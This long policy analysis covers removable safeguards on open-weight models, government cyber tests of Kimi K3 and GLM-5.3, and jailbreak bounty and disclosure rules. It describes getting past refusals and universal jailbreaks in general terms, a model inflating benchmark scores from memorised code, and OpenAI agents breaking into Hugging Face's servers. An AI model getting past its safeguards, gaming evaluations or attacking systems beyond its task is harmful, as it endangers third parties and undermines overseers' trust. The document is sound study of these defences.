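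That is a single comparison between two models that also differed in other ways. Halving the biology text is also a mild form of filtering, since a model may learn nearly as much from half of it as from all of it. O'Brien and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion the same month, in a paper whose title claims that filtering "builds tamper-resistant safeguards" into open-weight models. Both findings could be right if filtering works only when it is thorough.

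Even after thorough filtering of its training data, a model with a web browser can look up the information that was removed. Browsing was one of the main reasons the altered gpt-oss improved at biology. Filtering is also hard to apply to cybersecurity, since exploiting a program takes mostly the same knowledge as writing and repairing one.

In 2025, Wallace and colleagues listed training that makes safeguards hard to remove among the methods that developers still needed to work out. A year later, AISI wrote that refusal training is "often easily reversible" by anyone with the weights. It thinks that combining several techniques could reduce the risk, but that no current approach guarantees safety. None of the open-weight models that governments tested in 2026 appears to have had safeguards that seriously hindered the testers.

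### What testers found in 2026

AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (Zhipu is known abroad as Z.ai). Safeguards barely affected the results. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Separately, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, though well behind the best closed American models.

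Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

TechInformed reports that Moonshot released the weights anyway, under a custom licence. A licence gives the company grounds to sue someone who breaks its terms, but it does not prevent that person from running the model.

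Kimi K3 was much less capable at cyberattacks than the leading closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on about half the flaws.

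But the institutes had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. An attacker who can't jailbreak GPT-5.6 or Fable 5 can't use that ability, and may get more practical help from Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten runs. At that rate, ten more independent runs would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. That rate is a very rough estimate because it comes from only ten runs. The simulated network also had no defenders to notice the nine failures. On a real network, those failures would warn defenders, which is the main protection left when no developer safeguards are in place.

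Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the model. In those tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found that it could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of the model's normal performance.

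Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants tighter controls on models like this, so it has an interest in alarming results. But the security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

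Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the scores. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which makes the changes easier to spot. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it may inflate all the models' scores without changing their ranking much.

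Another result depends less on memory. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for real security flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits during the short time before users received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

Zhipu, whose open-weight model did best in these cyber tests, was among the Seoul signatories that still had no safety framework in late 2025. There may therefore be no written threshold to compare the model's results with.

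### How far open models trail closed ones

A closed model's safeguards keep an ability away from attackers only until an open-weight model has it too. Epoch AI and AISI have both estimated how long that takes.

| Source | Published | What it compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
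| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's later estimate is at the top of AISI's range, which may mean that the gap has stopped narrowing, or may only reflect the two organisations' different tests. AISI also says that its method probably underestimates open models slightly, because it didn't tune its set-up to get the best performance from them.

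Open models seem to lag further in cyber than in general ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests one reason. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude, and Anthropic's classifiers block the most dangerous cyber answers. A model trained on Claude's answers would therefore have had few of these in its training data. If this is right, a closed model's safeguards also slow the competitors who copy it.

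The idea is plausible but unproven, and GLM-5.3 is a reason not to rely on it. That model, from another Chinese company, nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench within weeks of Kimi K3 failing to achieve full control there. AISI had warned in July that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. On this one benchmark, open models took about four months to do so.

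To see what the lag means for safeguards, suppose the best closed models improve at a steady rate $g$ and open models follow $L$ months behind. If closed models' safeguards were perfect, attackers would have to use the open ones. The safeguards would then deny them

$$gt - g(t - L) = gL.$$

Good safeguards withhold about the last $L$ months of progress, whatever the date $t$. Safeguards on any particular ability lose most of their value after $L$ months, but by then the developer has newer abilities to guard. Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at 8 points on its capability index in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Perfect safeguards on every closed model would have kept roughly that much ability from attackers.

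Progress isn't steady, though, and the withheld part can include an important jump, such as the complete browser attack that GPT-6 Astra managed and Sol did not. A few months before the public gets that ability may help browser maintainers a lot.

The value of the lag depends on how defenders use it. AISI calls it "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A hospital that needs six months to update its systems would finish two months early if the lag were eight months, the middle of AISI's older range, but two weeks late if it were five and a half months, the middle of the newer range.

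Most of the strongest open models need far more computing power than people have at home, but attackers can rent computers, and the price does little to protect the hospital. By AISI's estimate, one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best closed models within a year.

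### The marginal-risk argument

Developers who release weights often argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to what attackers can already do. On this view, releasing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one can already be downloaded. OpenAI's second question about gpt-oss concerned marginal risk, and it found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most biology tests.

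The argument is sound, though limited. Withholding a model that attackers don't need protects nobody and deprives everyone else of something useful. Critics who point out that someone could misuse a new open model should also be able to say what that person would have done without it.

This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. Suppose each release is acceptable if it raises the best open model's score by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. After $n$ releases the score may have risen by $n\varepsilon$, which grows without limit as $n$ increases, even though every release passed its developer's own test.

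Epoch AI's capability index shows how small gains in open-weight models can add up. An updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 in May 2025, followed by Qwen3 at 145.8, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 146.5, Kimi K2.5 at 148.2, GLM-5.1 at 149.9 and, in April 2026, Kimi K2.6 at 151.6. No step was bigger than four points, and the uncertainty range for a single model was about ten points wide, so each developer could honestly have called its own contribution too small to measure. Together the steps came to more than nine points in eleven months, more than the gap between open and closed models. The index measures general ability, not danger, but dangerous abilities could accumulate in the same way.

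Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open models to High or Critical levels without any single large jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss, since its first question set a limit that didn't depend on what rivals had released.

The baseline for judging open releases is also a problem. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with both open and closed models, and used a version of o3 without refusals as a realistic stand-in for what an attacker could get by jailbreaking it. But on its severity scale, Anthropic rates a jailbreak lower when attackers can get the same help elsewhere, including from open models. A jailbroken closed model can therefore help to justify an open release, which can then make the jailbreak seem less severe, so neither developer has to fix anything.

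A fixed limit avoids this circularity, but it is hard to keep once another company has crossed it. If a competitor's open-weight model already has the capability the limit was meant to prevent, a developer that withholds its own model loses customers and prevents very little harm. Withholding it would still prevent some harm, because a second model may be cheaper to run, easier to retrain or less prone to inventing facts. Wallace and colleagues note that test scores can miss such differences. Whether these differences justify withholding the model depends on their size, which nobody seems to have measured for models above a dangerous threshold.

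### The case for open release

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service can't easily match, and AISI lists several. A hospital or government office can run the model without sending data to another company and can adapt it for its own work. No provider can change or discontinue the model. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes their argument that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to those attackers use. The signatories accepted that the risks are real. Many also make money from open models or from the chips and cloud services that run them.

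The best evidence for the letter's argument comes from Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers that month, Hugging Face tried to use Claude Opus and Fable to investigate. The safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* names GLM-5.2 as one of them. Wide safety margins do the most harm in cases like this, when they block people who are responding to an attack.

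Defenders can use open models without applying for access, which matters when a company is under attack and can't wait for approval. A closed developer could reply that vetted access would have solved the problem, since Glasswing and Daybreak Blue are meant to give defenders models with fewer restrictions without publishing the weights. However, programmes like these also favour organisations that the developer has already heard of.

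Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concludes more broadly that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, of the risk-management group SaferAI, told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't change its defences that fast. The Hugging Face case fits his objection quite well, because Hugging Face is a technology company with skilled staff who knew how to run the models, and most ransomware victims have no such staff.

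Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not sign the letter. According to CBS News, he rejects the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He too has a commercial interest, because Anthropic sells closed models. The open models of 2026 give his view some support, since wide access to their weights has so far produced thousands of versions without refusals and no widely adopted way to stop users from removing them.

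The benefits of releasing a model's weights probably outweigh the risks if the model stays below the dangerous thresholds even after the kind of retraining OpenAI gave gpt-oss, and this worst-case test is a reasonable way to check. The case for releasing a model above those thresholds is much weaker. A developer can restrict a hosted model the same afternoon it turns out to be more dangerous than expected, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but Moonshot and Zhipu can't restrict the copies of their models that people have already downloaded.

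## Who may report a jailbreak, and who grades it

A developer can fix a weakness in a hosted model only if it learns that the weakness exists. It often learns this from people it doesn't employ, such as the Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards.

Software companies have long encouraged such reports through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. AI companies were slower to pay for jailbreaks. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying people who found safety flaws in chatbot answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for some jailbreaks, but they usually require finders to keep them secret, and the companies decide what each jailbreak is worth.

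Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave criticised these arrangements in an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, so he would benefit from better pay and public credit for such work. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments and might get more work if independent testing expanded. But readers can check many of their complaints against the companies' own terms, which support most of them.

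### Where a finding can go

Universal jailbreaks for biology earn the highest bounties. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 and also runs all year. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about bounties that last only a month or two was therefore already out of date for biology.

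They also describe these two programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but both programmes now focus on biology. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* of July 2025 included chemistry questions. A jailbreak that produces only chemical weapon instructions doesn't seem to fit either current programme.

Both programmes require researchers to apply, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that anyone who isn't accepted has no safe way to report a biological or chemical jailbreak. This is slightly too strong, because Anthropic's May 2026 policy for its ordinary bug bounty excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, though it is unclear whether this applies to jailbreaks sent by email.

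OpenAI also has a public programme for safety problems. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes the company as saying that jailbreaks are outside the programme's scope. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* says the company may still accept a flaw that creates a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A serious jailbreak could easily meet the first condition but fail the second, because many jailbreaks have no discrete fix.

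Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks. When it brought Fable 5 back, it launched a HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. According to AI Frontiers, anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports.

| Programme | What it accepts | Who can submit | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Accepted applicants | Nothing the NDA covers |
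| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Accepted applicants | No jailbreak without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | The finding, once Anthropic has agreed the timing |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the cyber programme because of outside pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are more serious. The timing supports this view, since Anthropic announced the programme on the day the government lifted its controls. But there is a reasonable case for more secrecy in biology, because defenders can often repair software once they know how someone might attack it, whereas there may be no quick defence against a biological weapon.

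AI Frontiers reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that Google's programme accepts three of four categories of prompt attack and sends content violations elsewhere, which is consistent with the reported exclusion at Google.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two alternatives in Google's product: a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and a form for reporting illegal content, on which Google warns that it may take no action. Neither lets a researcher explain how a jailbreak works.

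### What the finder has to sign

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may reveal that it exists and that they take part, but they may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may keep, share and publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, put "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA. OpenAI used the same wording in 2025.

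Some secrecy is necessary, because a report may contain a working attack and dangerous answers, and because the companies' test questions would soon be useless if they were made public. But a ban on discussing repaired jailbreaks or correspondence is broader than these reasons require. Under such a ban, a finder who waited six months for a fix could not tell anyone how long it took.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks in the AI Frontiers article why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with it, especially when the company may not pay.

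The NDA can also make it harder to warn other companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each one, and in its ordinary bounty Anthropic promises never to restrict such reports. The biology bounty's terms have no similar exception, so a finder would apparently need Anthropic's permission to tell OpenAI about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models.

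These agreements restrict the finder more than the developer. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government about significant jailbreaks, and the Frontier Model Forum has arranged for members to share information about them. A confidential report may therefore reach people who need it, but outsiders can't tell how often this happens. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

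Researchers who avoid NDAs face a legal risk, because looking for jailbreaks usually means asking for things that the usage policy forbids. Software companies often offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Anthropic's ordinary bounty has one, but that promise covers research done under a policy that excludes jailbreaks. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls for stronger protection for independent researchers, as does the paper it presents, which Longpre and Appel wrote with 32 others.

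### Who decides how serious it is

In the biology bounties, the developer grades the finding. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to measure how detailed and accurate the answers are, and pays at its "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI's April contest had a clearer rule, which required one prompt to get the model to answer all five test questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Four answers might still be all that an attacker needed, but OpenAI could choose whether to pay for a partial success.

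The grade affects the payment, and Anthropic also plans to use its severity scale to decide how quickly to respond to cyber jailbreaks. If it grades a jailbreak too low, the fix may come too late. The company is also creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

Developers have an incentive to grade jailbreaks low because a serious one makes their safeguards look bad. Gleave says that even with FAR.AI, which has contacts at many of these companies, developers dispute its severity ratings, set their own repair schedules and don't guarantee that they will act. Finders have the opposite incentive, since a higher grade brings them more money and recognition.

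Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their rubrics in enough detail for an outside specialist to apply them. Someone who finds a jailbreak could appeal its grade to an independent expert, whom the company could overrule only with its leaders' approval. The company would also publish how often it overruled the expert. This seems like a good proposal because it would make systematic undergrading visible without revealing any jailbreaks. The published severity scales could already serve as rubrics for cyber.

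### The report to xAI

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper himself reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, using the safety email address that the company's bounty programme lists for problems with its models. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

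One unanswered email doesn't show how xAI usually treats reports, and the company may have read Barton-Cooper's and fixed the problem without telling him. But FAR.AI still found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 nine months later. Without a reply, Barton-Cooper also couldn't tell whether to wait, try someone else or warn the public.

He and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may explain such silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. They also note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though the company later withdrew its support.

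This shows that OpenAI worries about liability, but not why xAI failed to answer an email. A small or disorganised safety team could equally explain that. Ignoring reports also seems a poor legal strategy, because the automated reply is evidence that the warning arrived, and a plaintiff could argue that xAI knew about the danger and did nothing.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to stay silent

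The best reason to publish a jailbreak is that other people can act on it. Rival developers can test their own models, outsiders can check the fix, and customers can take the weakness into account. Researchers also want credit. If they have no legitimate way to get credit or payment, some may post the method online or sell it. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic has warned about a black market for jailbreaks.

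The best reason not to publish a jailbreak method is that it may help attackers. FAR.AI's test used mostly public techniques, which produced universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers of the latter two models could read the same public material. This suggests that publication does the most harm when developers don't use published methods to improve their safeguards.

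Developers also have less admirable reasons for silence. Admitting a weakness can embarrass them, and it can help the people suing them, as OpenAI's post about long conversations may do in the Raine case. Developers learned from the Fable 5 shutdown that even a jailbreak they considered minor could get a new model taken off the market.

The danger to the public mainly justifies withholding the method. A developer can usually disclose a jailbreak's existence, severity and repair date without explaining how to reproduce it. Anthropic disclosed the Amazon bypass roughly this way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers but allow finders to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set waiting period. They would also let finders tell governments and other affected companies.

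Even a general description may give a skilled attacker a useful hint, so some jailbreaks might need a longer wait before disclosure. But this risk justifies much less secrecy than the current agreements require.

### How software security handles it

The compromise in software security is called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the company that makes the software, or to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988. The coordinator tells the other affected companies. Everyone keeps the flaw secret for a limited period, often a few months, while the companies prepare fixes. The coordinator then publishes an advisory, and the researcher can describe the finding publicly.

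The time limit gives researchers leverage because a company that does nothing will eventually have to explain why. In its ordinary bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that AI needs its own version of this system because machine-learning models create different problems. For jailbreaks, the biggest difference is that repairs are less definitive. A programmer can often remove a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but retraining a classifier only makes a jailbreak less likely to work, and a variant may still get through. Anthropic acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. If a jailbreak is never clearly fixed, a rule that the finder must wait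 for a fix could make them wait indefinitely.

Google's stated reason for not wanting a disclosure programme for jailbreaks is that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both may be right about different jailbreaks. Even if Google is right about most of them, it would still benefit from learning about them early, because it can't start fixing a jailbreak until it knows about it.

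A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* quotes the researcher Ruth Appel, who calls such flaws "transferable" and says they can appear in systems with similar training data or designs. Suppose a jailbreak works on five companies' models, and each company has an independent 80% chance of repairing its own within three months (an invented figure). The chance that all five finish in time is

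$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%.$$

Publishing the method after three months would then probably expose at least one company's model, while waiting for every company to fix its model would let the slowest one decide when the public finds out. If the jailbreak also works on an open-weight model, the old copies will stay vulnerable whatever the deadline.

Warning the public also has different benefits. Someone who learns about a flaw in their web browser can update it or use another one. The likely victims of a cyberattack or biological weapon may never have used the model and can't protect themselves by updating it. Publication helps them only indirectly, by putting pressure on the developer or informing governments.

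The developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards for everyone at once, whereas many people take months to install a software update. When a good repair does exist, the period of secrecy could therefore be shorter than it usually is for software.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Longpre, Appel and their co-authors proposed a central "Disclosure Coordination Center" in 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a similar clearing house for jailbreaks, which would check who was submitting a report, grade the finding with help from specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help the finder publish. It would also pay bounties funded by the developers and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the repairs took.

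Such an organisation would address most of the problems with the current system if developers cooperated. However, if it relied on developers for money, it might hesitate to give them bad grades.

The FLARE-AI tool already does a small part of this job. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced its release on July 1 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). They estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. In the survey behind the tool, reporting forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

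Users of FLARE-AI first state whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously. They also state whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal, and FLARE-AI directs those cases to the appropriate authorities. Users then fill in at least six fields, and as many as 30 for a detailed report. FLARE-AI suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report, but users make the final choice.

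CERT/CC is one possible recipient of jailbreak reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts will review the reports and arrange disclosure with affected companies where they think it is warranted. The experts can also give a flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for publicly known software flaws.

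At its release, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they haven't yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. It also doesn't grade jailbreaks or require anyone to reply, so it could have helped Barton-Cooper contact CERT/CC as well as xAI, but xAI would still have been free not to answer.

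Wider sharing also increases the risk of a leak. If a report goes to 30 organisations and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%.$$

It therefore makes sense to send a dangerous method only to a coordinator and the developers whose models it affects, and to send everyone else a less detailed notice. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports centrally. A clearing house that graded jailbreaks and tracked whether they were fixed would have to keep records, so it would need very good security.

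### What to infer when a developer publishes no gaps

AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a developer that has published no gaps almost certainly has some. The developer may not have looked for them, outsiders may not have been able to report them, or the developer may have decided not to publish them.

How much this silence reveals about the developer's safeguards depends on how easily a developer with weak ones could also stay silent. Suppose half of all developers have strong safeguards. Let $a$ be the chance that one of them publishes no serious gaps, and $b$ the same chance for a developer with weak safeguards. Among the silent developers, the share with strong safeguards is

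$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If developers rarely publish gaps whatever the quality of their safeguards, $a$ and $b$ might both be 90%. The share is then 50%, the same as before, so the silence reveals nothing. If independent experts test every model and publish their results, a developer with weak safeguards might have only a 10% chance of a clean record. The share then rises to 90%. (All these figures are invented.)

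The record so far is closer to the first case. FAR.AI's test found that Grok had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's models, although someone who compared OpenAI's account of AISI's jailbreaks with the low violation rates in xAI's model cards might have expected the opposite.

The two companies that did well in that test, OpenAI and Anthropic, pay for jailbreaks, while Google and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. Four models are too few to show that bounties make safeguards stronger, and companies that spend heavily on safeguards are probably also more willing to pay people to test them.

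Confidential bounties make a lack of published results harder to interpret. When OpenAI doubled its reward for biology jailbreaks, it didn't say whether anyone had won the previous one. It may have raised the reward because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or because it wanted more people to apply. Participants who know more can't share it without permission.

A developer's clean record is therefore evidence of working safeguards only if the developer lets independent researchers test its models and publish what they find. If it doesn't, tests by outsiders such as FAR.AI are a much better guide.

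## What the frameworks require once a gap is known, and what the law enforces

A developer that confirms a jailbreak can repair the safeguard, restrict the model, take it offline or do nothing. Safety frameworks are much more specific about what a developer must do before a release than about what it must do if a safeguard fails later. EU and Californian law now back some of the developers' promises with fines, but if nobody has yet used the jailbreak to cause harm, the choice is still mostly the developer's.

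### What counts as enough protection

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group of safety leaders recommends what to do, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The other companies describe a similar arrangement in different words.

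| Company and version | What counts as sufficient protection | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For biology, classifiers "at least as robust" as its first set; overall, benefits that justify the remaining risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A safety case, meaning a structured argument that the model is safe enough, which the company finds adequate | An internal governance body |
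| Meta, February 2025 | Mitigations that bring the risk down to a moderate level | A leadership team |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group |
| SpaceXAI (xAI), June 2026 | Risks that the company judges "acceptable" | The company |

In every row, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the protection is enough. To argue that OpenAI broke its framework by releasing GPT-5.6, a critic would have to argue that OpenAI's leaders judged the risk unreasonably. AISI's universal jailbreaks are evidence of that but don't prove it.

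None of these standards requires a model without jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong case that their biology safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". Safeguards can meet that standard even if a jailbreak works once, or works for a week until Anthropic blocks it. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation but says it can't guarantee that it will against attackers who keep adapting.

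Surprisingly, none of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about hacking. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that could sabotage their developer or other important institutions, and one covers AI that automates research. Anthropic takes cyber risk seriously and can still discuss it in its regular reports, but the safeguards that Amazon's researchers got past on Fable 5 don't correspond to any threshold in the policy.

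Meta's thresholds cover cyberattacks and are defined by outcomes rather than abilities. The Frontier Model Forum lists three such outcomes: an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them, and widespread economic damage through fraud and scams. Anthropic's cyber classifiers for Fable 5 don't cover fraud, so fraud could count towards a threshold at Meta but be an ordinary policy violation at Anthropic.

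OpenAI may soon replace its current text. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases and a review that a model must pass before each new stage, from training to use by employees to public release. These decisions "may be reviewed" by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the wording leaves open which decisions get that review.

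### The ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's earlier policies included something close to a rule about known jailbreaks. They grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that crossed certain capability thresholds needed ASL-3 protections, which consisted of a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights.

In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for four layers of deployment safeguards: access limits, real-time classifiers, slower but more detailed monitoring, and a procedure for detecting and responding to new jailbreaks. Staff would retrain the classifiers on each new jailbreak method and test them again. If a fix wasn't immediately possible, they could change the model's instructions to reinforce its limits until it was.

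These plans were not binding, but version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect the same month, required a prompt response to jailbreaks, and version 2.2, from May 2025, kept that requirement. Anthropic had to show that it would find and repair jailbreaks promptly enough to keep the system from meaningfully helping someone cause a catastrophe. If it couldn't meet that standard, even with temporary measures, it had to withdraw the model. The policy set no deadline, so "promptly" depended on how much damage an attacker could do while the jailbreak still worked. That might mean hours for a universal jailbreak in biology and months for a narrow one that reveals textbook material.

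In principle, this rule was better than a fixed deadline. But it was hard for outsiders to check whether Anthropic had followed it, because only Anthropic knew when it had learned of a jailbreak and what the jailbreak could do.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 later that month, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. Version 2.2 had taken effect eight days earlier, and its security standard no longer required Anthropic to guard against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argues that the biological threat comes from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The argument is reasonable, and it makes the jailbreak safeguards more important. But Anthropic can expect suspicion for changing the standard just before it first had to meet it.

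### What version 3 removed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy had committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't provide the required protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

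Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections for biology and promised to "maintain or improve" them. For future capability levels, it dropped its lists of required controls as "overly rigid" and now describes the argument a developer should be able to make instead. It also added public Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for better safeguards, and public Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the danger from its models.

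The most important requirement for a known jailbreak is in the rules for Risk Reports. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises to follow that description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. So if Anthropic let a biology safeguard weaken for two months and then disclosed this in its next report, it could have followed the procedure, although it might have broken its separate promise to maintain its protections. Under version 2.2, letting the safeguard weaken for two months could itself have been a violation.

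Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective-action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped to strengthen its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

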